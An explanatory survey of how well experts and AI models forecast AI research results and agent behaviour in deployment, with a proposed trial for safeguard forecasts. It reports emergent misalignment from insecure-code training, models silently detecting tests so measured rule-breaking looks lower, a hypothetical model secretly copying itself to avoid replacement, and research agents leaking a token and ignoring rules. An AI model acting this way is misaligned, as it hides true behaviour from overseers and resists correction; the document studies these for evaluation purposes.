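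### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts which of two competing methods from the same conference paper had done better. A pair might be two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The winner was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. Taking both methods from the same paper made the comparison fairer.

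The 25 experts worked in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. They formed five groups, each covering one topic, such as reasoning or AI agents, and judged 45 pairs in all. They had written an average of 19 papers each, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair.

The groups' majority votes picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, no better than flipping a coin. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill. But voting should have made even modest skill easier to see. If each expert had been right 60% of the time and their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right in about 31 pairs.

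The experts' mistakes were probably not independent. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Random guessing would produce about 69% agreement, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts therefore seem to have shared some opinions, but these didn't help them pick the better idea. One may have been a preference for mathematical complexity, since Wen and colleagues found that experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one.

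Wen and colleagues also combined the answers of the most accurate expert on each topic, and these were right for 27 of the 45 pairs (60%). This isn't evidence of skill, because the experts were chosen for their accuracy on those same pairs. If five people each flip coins to answer nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average.

The outcomes were at least partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the winner in 29 of the 45 pairs the experts had judged and in 77% of the full set of 1,585. Luck could explain part of its seven-pair lead over the experts, but not its score on the full set. Without the training, GPT-4.1 got only about half right, even with the search tool.

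Feedback is a likely reason for the difference. The model was trained on thousands of predictions with known answers, whereas a researcher sees the results of a few dozen projects and reads mostly about methods that worked. The model may also have learned superficial patterns that correlate with success. Wen and colleagues tested for many such patterns and found the model fairly robust, but they couldn't rule this out. The model also picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas.

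### Ratings before and after the work

Those unpublished ideas came from *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which started with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 24 written by an AI system and 19 by human experts. Expert reviewers scored the written ideas. Another 43 researchers then each spent about 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had written the ideas.

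| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The first reviewers expected the AI ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ones. After the projects were completed, the AI ideas scored 0.7 points lower than the human ones. With 43 projects, that 0.7-point difference isn't statistically significant, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did.

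Si and colleagues found that scores before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. The steady scores for human ideas therefore don't show that reviewers could tell which of those ideas would work. Disagreement between reviewers probably explains part of the weak correlation, since it would lower the correlation even if the ideas' quality were easy to judge.

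Another possible reason, judging by the first reviewers' comments, is that many assumed the method would work and scored how interesting it would then be. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and went on to describe a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". A funder who read such a score as a forecast of success would be too optimistic. Once the experiments had been run, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which few had mentioned when reading the proposals.

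Changes to the plans explain little of the fall. The plans for six of the AI ideas had people judging the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

### A result that few people expected

A well-known surprise in recent AI safety research is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to respond to coding requests with code that had security holes, without telling the user about them. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis.

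In the 2026 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says the team ran "a little survey" in which people tried to predict the result without knowing that the team had already found it. The respondents didn't expect the result, and Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it. He doesn't say how many people answered, who they were or how the team worded the question.

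Without those details, readers can't score the forecasts, because someone who gives a result a 30% chance doesn't expect it but isn't badly wrong when it happens. The team also ran the survey because it had a surprising result, so this case, like the lost-wallet study, shows that experts can miss something important but doesn't show how often they do.

It also shows why forecasts have to be made before the result is known. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, one referee calls the result "very surprising". Another calls it an "unexpected generalisation effect" in a first report, then argues in a second that it "isn't surprising", because earlier work had found a single internal feature that controls whether models refuse requests. Betley and his co-authors reply that the earlier work explains a different behaviour. A model that no longer refuses requests helps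 people who ask for harmful things, whereas their models gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. A forecaster who relied on the earlier work might therefore have predicted the wrong result.

The extent of emergent misalignment is hard to guess in a new case, even for someone who knows about the phenomenon. Training on the same insecure code mostly did not cause the problem when the user in the training examples requested it for a computer security class. Betley and his co-authors also describe later work in which other researchers mixed bad training examples with good ones. With insecure code, about 75% of the examples had to be bad before the model became broadly misaligned, while 25% was enough with medical advice. A survey question about differences like these would test knowledge of effect modifiers better than a question about whether the phenomenon exists.

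### When safety researchers agree

Many questions in AI safety have no benchmark to settle them, so researchers often judge proposals by each other's opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models can predict those opinions. A model wrote proposals for safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. From these scores, Baig and colleagues built a test of 92 pairs of proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal that one confident researcher clearly preferred.

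When an experienced researcher prefers a proposal, other experienced researchers would choose the same one an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate comes from comparing each preference with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who held it. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences.

The 77% is a rate of agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. Agreement does put limits on accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better. When two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right, and when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on a share *a* of the pairs, their average accuracy must lie between

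(1 − *a*)/2 and (1 + *a*)/2.

With 77% agreement, the experts' average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. It reaches 88.5% only if they are right every time they agree. That is a risky assumption, because the natural language processing experts agreed more than chance would explain and were still right only half the time.

The 77% also comes from the clearest cases. Before discussion or any filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, so their average accuracy couldn't have been above 76.5%. Agreement was slightly higher, at 59%, for preferences that researchers felt strongly about. After discussion, agreement on strong preferences rose to 68%, and counting only large differences in score raised it further. A funder who asks one safety researcher for a quick opinion is getting a judgment more like those behind the 53% figure.

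### Knowing which results are predictable

A forecaster who is usually wrong can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts know this, using 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own specialism and rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment.

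The experts answered only about 20% of the questions correctly, and guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions alone would have given an overall score of at least 10%. But their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they rated impossible to predict to about 80% on those they rated very feasible. The 15 AI models had similar overall accuracy, between 14% and 26%, but it stayed about the same whatever rating they gave. The models did better on questions the experts had rated predictable, so the experts' ratings reflected something about the questions and not only the experts' own abilities.

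Experts' accuracy was 20% overall. If it was 5% even on the questions they rated lowest, they can have given the top rating to no more than about a fifth of the questions. For most experiments, they could usefully say only that the experiment needed to be run.

These ratings mainly compare questions, so they don't contradict the SSPP finding that confident people were less accurate. It is less clear whether AI researchers can also tell which results are predictable. In the TASTE study, strong confidence before discussion was associated with only slightly higher agreement, which doesn't measure accuracy. Natural scientists may find it easier to tell because some of their results follow from established principles, while AI researchers have few such principles for predicting which training method will work best.

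### Current models as forecasters

The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones can predict the results of AI experiments to some extent without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as recognising dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Five models then read the program, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

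| Model | Correct direction | *R*² | Slope of prediction on result | Implied calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

*R*² is the squared correlation between predictions and results, so the best model accounted for about half of the variation. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that every model underestimated the size of changes. That column shows how much the prediction rises when the result rises by one unit, whereas the calibration slope shows how much the result rises when the prediction rises by one unit. The two slopes multiply to give *R*², so dividing Opus 5.5's *R*² of 0.49 by its fourth-column slope of 0.61 gives a calibration slope of 0.80. Someone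 using its predictions should therefore shrink them by about a fifth rather than enlarge them. The conclusion of Bansal and colleagues is accurate in that the largest actual changes exceeded their predictions, as happens with any imperfect forecast, but the largest predictions also tended to exceed the actual changes.

Good performance on one task was a poor guide to performance on another. Astra's *R*² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. The figures for predicting direction may also overstate the models' skill, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. Those changes had to be plausible, and many had the opposite of the intended effect, but a forecaster could still do better by recognising whether a change was meant to raise or lower the score. Researchers normally propose only changes they hope will help. Bansal and colleagues collected no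 human predictions.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with people at designing experiments rather than forecasting their results. They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave experts and models the same eight research problems. Each person or model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The comparison used only the best human attempt at each problem. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as these experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

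The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest experts were also more careful than the economists and psychologists who seemed to overlook noise when they forecast how incentives would rank in a different task, perhaps because people who run experiments themselves see the noise directly.

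Researchers with quick feedback can also do well without being good forecasters, because they can try something, see the score and change course. To measure forecasting on its own, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of the experiments. They divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, of which chance variation accounted for at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask the human experts to make the same predictions.

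### Using results from another training setup

In none of these tests did forecasters see a result from one setting and predict the result in another. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its forecaster is an AI model, Claude Opus 5. The researchers used five setups for training small language models, each with its own standard recipe, and recorded the effects of changing the recipes. Opus 5 then predicted the effects of 71 changes in one setup, either with no records or with 244 records from the other four.

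The records raised the average rank-order correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.63 to 0.73, with an improvement in all five setups. The size of the effects remained harder to predict, with the average error falling by only about 7% and rising in one setup.

A simpler method did much worse with the same records. It looked up the most similar changes in the other setups and predicted a similar effect, much like a no-change forecast. Its average correlation was 0.36, well below Opus 5's without any records.

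For example, changes involving Muon, a method for adjusting a model's internal settings during training, had mostly improved results in the other setups. The simple method therefore predicted that a similar change, a variant of Muon, would improve results by 0.018 in a setup called Nanochat. (The units measure how well a model predicts text.) The variant actually made results worse by 0.036. Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, so there was presumably less to gain from it. Opus 5, which had read the description of Nanochat but had no records, predicted that results would worsen by 0.035.

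The starting recipe was an effect modifier, and knowing the target's recipe was enough for a forecaster to avoid the mistake. But Wang and colleagues also found that records from the target setup helped more than records from other setups. In a simulated research project with 24 experiments to choose, records from other setups raised the best improvement that Opus 5 found by 11.6%, while the same number of records from the target setup raised it by 15.8%. All five setups trained small models to predict text, so they resembled each other far more closely than a test environment resembles an agent's work with real users.

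## Forecasting how AI agents behave in open deployment

Researchers have recorded forecasts for only a few studies of AI in realistic work, covering programming, laboratory biology, job interviews and AI research. In the programming and biology studies, people used AI models as assistants, so those forecasts show how well experts predict AI's usefulness outside tests, but not how well they predict what an agent will do on its own.

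### AI tools for experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with predictions from economists, machine learning experts and the developers.

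| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast of 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast of 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown, so chance probably doesn't explain why the experts got the direction of the effect wrong. A forecast of no effect would have missed by 19 percentage points, about a third of the experts' error. Most of the experts could earn up to $50 for accuracy. Under METR's formula, a forecast of no effect would have earned about $49, and a forecast of a 39% reduction about $18.

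Two earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks had found time savings of 56% and 21%. The experts' forecasts were almost exactly halfway between these figures. This may be a coincidence, but they would have made the same forecasts by applying the earlier results without adjustment. METR had told them about the projects, which were large and mature. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well, so familiarity was probably an effect modifier, since an assistant is less useful to someone who already knows where to look.

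The developers could still tell which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down more on tasks where they had expected it to save less. Their forecasts could have helped them choose when to use AI, even though they were wrong about its average effect.

The slowdown did not recur in a second experiment, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten returning developers (95% interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for 47 new recruits (−15% to +9%). METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some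 people from taking part.

Taken at face value, the figure for returning developers is 37 points from the 2025 result and about 20 from the experts' 2025 forecasts. The experts were badly wrong about the tools METR tested, but for the next generation of tools, their forecasts would have been more accurate than METR's 2025 result.

The developers' ranking of tasks seems to have remained useful. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, compared with 6% overall. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by July 2026. Kwa based this on economic models and the amount of code the company merged, not on an experiment.

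In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026 and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 in March 2027. The 2027 forecast can't be checked yet, and asking the same people again next year would only compare one impression with another. The developers in the 2025 trial still believed that AI had saved them time after they had finished the work, so scoring the forecast fairly requires an independent measure.

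### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between the groups in the share who completed all three core tasks.

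In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts of this trial from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were in. The last column below is each group's second figure divided by its first.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
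| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, which is true of their predictions of the success rates. But the virologists most accurately predicted the ratio between the two groups' rates, because they overestimated novices in both groups. They misjudged how hard the work was for a beginner more than how much AI would help. The comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists.

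The trial also measured the ratio imprecisely, because only nine people finished all three tasks. Its 95% interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, includes every ratio in the table. So forecasters clearly expected too many novices to succeed, but it is less clear that they overestimated AI's relative benefit. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

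Copying results from computer-based tests would have produced a worse forecast. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. Applying that factor to the internet group's 6.6% gives 22% for the group with AI, but the actual figure was 5.2%. Every group of forecasters expected a factor smaller than 3.4, so they seem to have allowed for some of the difference between answering questions and handling cells. However, they made their forecasts before that study appeared, so they were not adjusting its result.

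After learning the outcome, the forecasters expected a success rate of 7% with AI if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts come closer to testing transfer, because the forecasters had to predict how newer models would change a known result.

### Job interviews by voice agents

Professional recruiters underestimated an AI interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. According to Chicago Booth, most of the recruiters surveyed at the firm expected the AI agent to do no better than human interviewers, but interviews by the agent raised job offers by 12%.

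These forecasters knew the firm, the jobs and the applicants, so a lack of local knowledge does not explain their mistake. They may have known less about the agent, or disliked the idea that it could do their work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs. Still, this case is the closest of these to open deployment, because the agent spoke to real applicants with jobs at stake. It also shows that lowering every forecast of AI's benefits would be wrong, because some are already too low.

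### Twelve expectations about research agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to the web and computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded each agent's work as they would a conference submission. Twelve collaborators had recorded their expectations beforehand, though one skipped some questions.

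| Question | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Would the authors rate the paper a weak accept or better? | Median probability of 30% | No, for both papers |
| Would the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would it get stuck in a loop of errors? | 9 of 11 said yes | No |
| Would it report results selectively? | 7 of 11 said yes | No evidence of it |
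| Would the paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes |
| Would it take a catastrophic action? | 2 of 11 said yes | None reported |

The respondents were right that the agents had weak judgement, but underestimated their engineering skill and honesty. The agents debugged their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted.

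The 30% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.09 for each paper, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Among the individual forecasters, two gave 10% or less and one gave 95%. The published ranges imply an average individual score between about 0.15 and 0.23, with the 95% forecast contributing at least a third of the sum of the individual scores. Averaging opinions helped here, but two papers are far too few to tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

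Another forecast was hard to score because the question was loosely worded. The respondents gave a median probability of 60% that the agent would either answer the question in a novel and defensible way or impress the reviewers. The agents did not answer the questions, but the reviewers praised their literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. People could reasonably disagree about whether this counts. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris both answered the survey and later helped review one of the papers, so they were partly judging their own forecasts.

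A second agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, attempted one of the questions and made many of the same mistakes. The first agents had left more than half of their model budget unspent, but this one spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It is easy to make forecasts about agents too vague to be wrong. A forecast of "poor use of resources" would have been right both times, even though predicting how much money would be left required knowing which agent was running.

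### Why agent results are harder to transfer

Forecasts about AI agents have to allow for changes in people, places and delivery, as forecasts in social science do, but the treatment itself can also change before researchers finish measuring it. One of the biology trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), counted four new leading models released during the trial, and Hong and colleagues gave participants two of them part-way through. A company may similarly test one version of an agent and deploy another, so a forecaster has to predict the effects of both the new model and the new setting.

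Long runs can turn a small difference into a large one. If an agent has a chance *r* of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, the share of runs with at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*,

where *n* is the number of steps. Suppose a safety instruction halves *r* from 0.2% to 0.1%.

| Steps per run | Runs with a violation, no instruction | Runs with a violation, with instruction | Reduction |
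|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 point |
| 500 | 63.2% | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| 5,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

The instruction works equally well at every step, but its measured effect rises and then almost disappears as runs get longer. The earlier example of short and long tasks assumed the effect at each length was known, whereas here a forecaster has to work out the effect at a length nobody has tested.

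The steps in a real task are not independent, which could make the pattern better or worse. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, but it may also stop following instructions as the work goes on. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore before writing, then ignored them later in the run. A one-hour test could have missed this.

People also change what they do once they have an agent. Some of METR's developers chose different kinds of tasks because of AI, and some worked on something else while an agent was running. Because having the agent changes the mix of tasks in deployment, usage records from before it arrived can't supply the right weights for the transport formula. Attackers can also adapt by looking for inputs that get around a new safeguard. Other agents may respond to the first one's behaviour in ways that a test with fixed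 replies leaves out.

Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, another model from that month, Anthropic reported that the model was aware of being tested a significant share of the time and did not always say so.

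Test results are hard to correct when an agent can detect a test without saying so. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it detects a test and in 6% of runs otherwise, and it detects 80% of tests. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2%, while the rate in deployment is 6%. Researchers might discard the test runs in which the agent mentions a test. But if it mentions only half of the tests it detects, 60 of every 100 runs will remain, and it will have silently detected the test in 40 of them. The average rate in those 60 runs is (40 × 1 + 20 × 6)/60, or 2.7%, still less than half of the true rate. An expert who doubts a reassuring test result for this reason may be right that the measured rate is too low but have little basis for guessing by how much.

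### Questionnaires and conduct

Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do, instead of running an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that learns its developer will soon replace it. A researcher using a questionnaire would tell the model this directly, add that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent at work might instead find the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to recognise that the email mattered and think of copying itself without being prompted, and it could then use tools to act. They argue that the two cases differ in the model's inputs, possible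 actions, interactions with its environment and internal processing. Predicting behaviour from a questionnaire also requires assuming that a model can, and tends to, report accurately what it would do in circumstances it has never met.

The argument resembles the evidence from vaccination messages, where stated intentions were a poor guide to behaviour. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their own evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open. Results in one setting may help predict results in another even when the two settings differ. Questionnaire answers could get every rate of bad behaviour wrong and still rank models correctly. To test this, researchers would need to give the same models questionnaires and real tasks, then compare the rankings. Until then, the argument is a good reason to distrust a forecast based only on questionnaires, but it doesn't show how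 large the error will be.

### What fast feedback can teach

AI researchers have some advantages over the economists and psychologists whose forecasts have disappointed. They can run the same agent again at low cost, change one instruction and read a record of every action it took. Casey and colleagues waited seven years to learn how well their programme in Sierra Leone had lasted, whereas Kirgis and colleagues did pilot runs, read the logs, changed the agents' instructions and ran the agents again for six days. A researcher who does this often may develop a sense of how agents fail that a survey of outsiders would miss.

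The respondents to that survey had not seen the pilot results, so their mistakes are weak evidence about how well people who had seen them would predict. Someone who had watched an agent repair its computing environment would probably not have predicted a loop of errors. The agents in the pilots also stopped exploring too early. Kirgis and colleagues added a minimum period for exploration, but the agents in the main runs had the same problem. A forecaster who saw the problem in the pilots and expected it to persist would have been right.

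However, people learn to predict what happens in deployment only if they see the results and can compare them with the alternative. METR's developers did real work with AI for weeks and still misjudged its effect. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't compare the times. Experience was more informative in the biology trial, where novices who used AI came to think it less helpful over the weeks, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Repeated failures in the laboratory were probably easier to notice than a few minutes lost on a programming task.

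Reading logs doesn't settle every dispute either. In the agent study, the researchers disagreed about whether the agents had failed because they lacked creativity, reasoned poorly or got stuck on an early idea. Each explanation implies a different forecast for a new task.

Incidents in deployment provide feedback from the target setting, but a published incident alone is not enough to score a forecast. One of the research agents saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. A researcher who had warned that agents might leak credentials could point to this as a success. To score the warning, readers would need to know what probability the researcher gave, over how many runs, and which other warnings did not come true. Otherwise, someone who lists 50 possible failures can claim success whenever one of them occurs. Surprising cases such as emergent misalignment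 can make experts look worse at forecasting than they are, because people remember the failures that nobody predicted and forget the correct predictions.

An incident count also needs a denominator, because ten leaks in a thousand runs is a rate a thousand times higher than ten in a million. Companies choose which incidents to investigate and publish, so a rise in reports may reflect better monitoring rather than worse behaviour.

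### A test of transfer forecasts

None of the forecasts collected before these studies predicted how an agent's measured result in a test environment would change in deployment. A company that already runs an agent could collect such forecasts. For example, it might do so when comparing safeguards meant to stop a customer service agent from offering refunds above a set limit or breaking other minor company rules.

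The company would first test each safeguard in its usual test environment, randomly choosing which runs have it. It would then repeat the experiment in deployment with the same model version and definition of a violation. Reviewers would judge the logs without knowing which runs had the safeguard. If violation rates are near 10%, about 1,800 tasks in each group are enough to measure a difference with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

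Before the deployment trial, forecasters would see the test results, their standard errors and a description of the customers' tasks. A random half would also see recent usage logs, and comparing the two halves would show whether facts about the target setting improve the forecasts. Each forecaster would give the expected change in the effect, a range and the reasons for the change. They would type their numbers because a slider's range can influence the answer.

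The invented results below are reductions in rule-breaking, in percentage points.

| Safeguard | Effect in tests | Pooled forecast for deployment | Effect in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reminder | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Human approval | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Second AI model as checker | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer permissions | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The no-change forecast copies the first column of numbers. Its squared errors add up to 16 + 16 + 0 + 1 = 33, while those of the experts add up to 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 12. A simple measure of their skill is

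1 − 12/33 = 0.64,

which means that they removed 64% of the no-change forecast's squared error. A score of zero would mean that their judgement about the change had added nothing, and a negative score that it had made the forecast worse.

But the experts might have achieved this just by expecting every safeguard to work less well outside the tests. The company should therefore also score a rule that reduces every test result by the same percentage, taken from earlier trials. If that percentage were 30%, the rule would give forecasts of 5.6, 4.2, 3.5 and 2.8, with squared errors adding up to about 14.5. That is 56% less than the no-change error, so the experts would be only slightly ahead of a rule that uses no knowledge of the individual safeguards. A lead that small would mean little with only four safeguards, so a real test would need dozens, perhaps from several companies.

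The company should also score the forecasters' reasons. To do this, it could take two intermediate measurements of each safeguard, one by reweighting the test results to match the mix of tasks in deployment and the other by replaying recorded customer tasks in the test environment.

| Measurement of human approval | Reduction in rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| Original tests | 6 points |
| Tests reweighted to the deployment mix | 5 points |
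| Recorded customer tasks, replayed | 5 points |
| Deployment | 2 points |

Here the mix of tasks explains only 1 point of the fall. A forecaster who predicted 2 points because customers' tasks are longer would have the right number for mostly the wrong reason. The other 3 points appear only in live use. Staff may have approved requests without reading them, or the agent may have behaved differently once it was no longer in a test. Records of how long staff spent on each approval would help separate these explanations. When the company changes the model, it could repeat the tests and ask for new forecasts before releasing the new version to customers.

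This design works for common, minor violations. For a harm that occurs in one task in a thousand, detecting that a safeguard halves the rate would take about 47,000 tasks in each group. If the harm is serious, nobody should withhold the safeguard from half of an agent's tasks. Forecasters could build a track record on refund rules and similar policies, but that skill might not extend to rare and severe failures.
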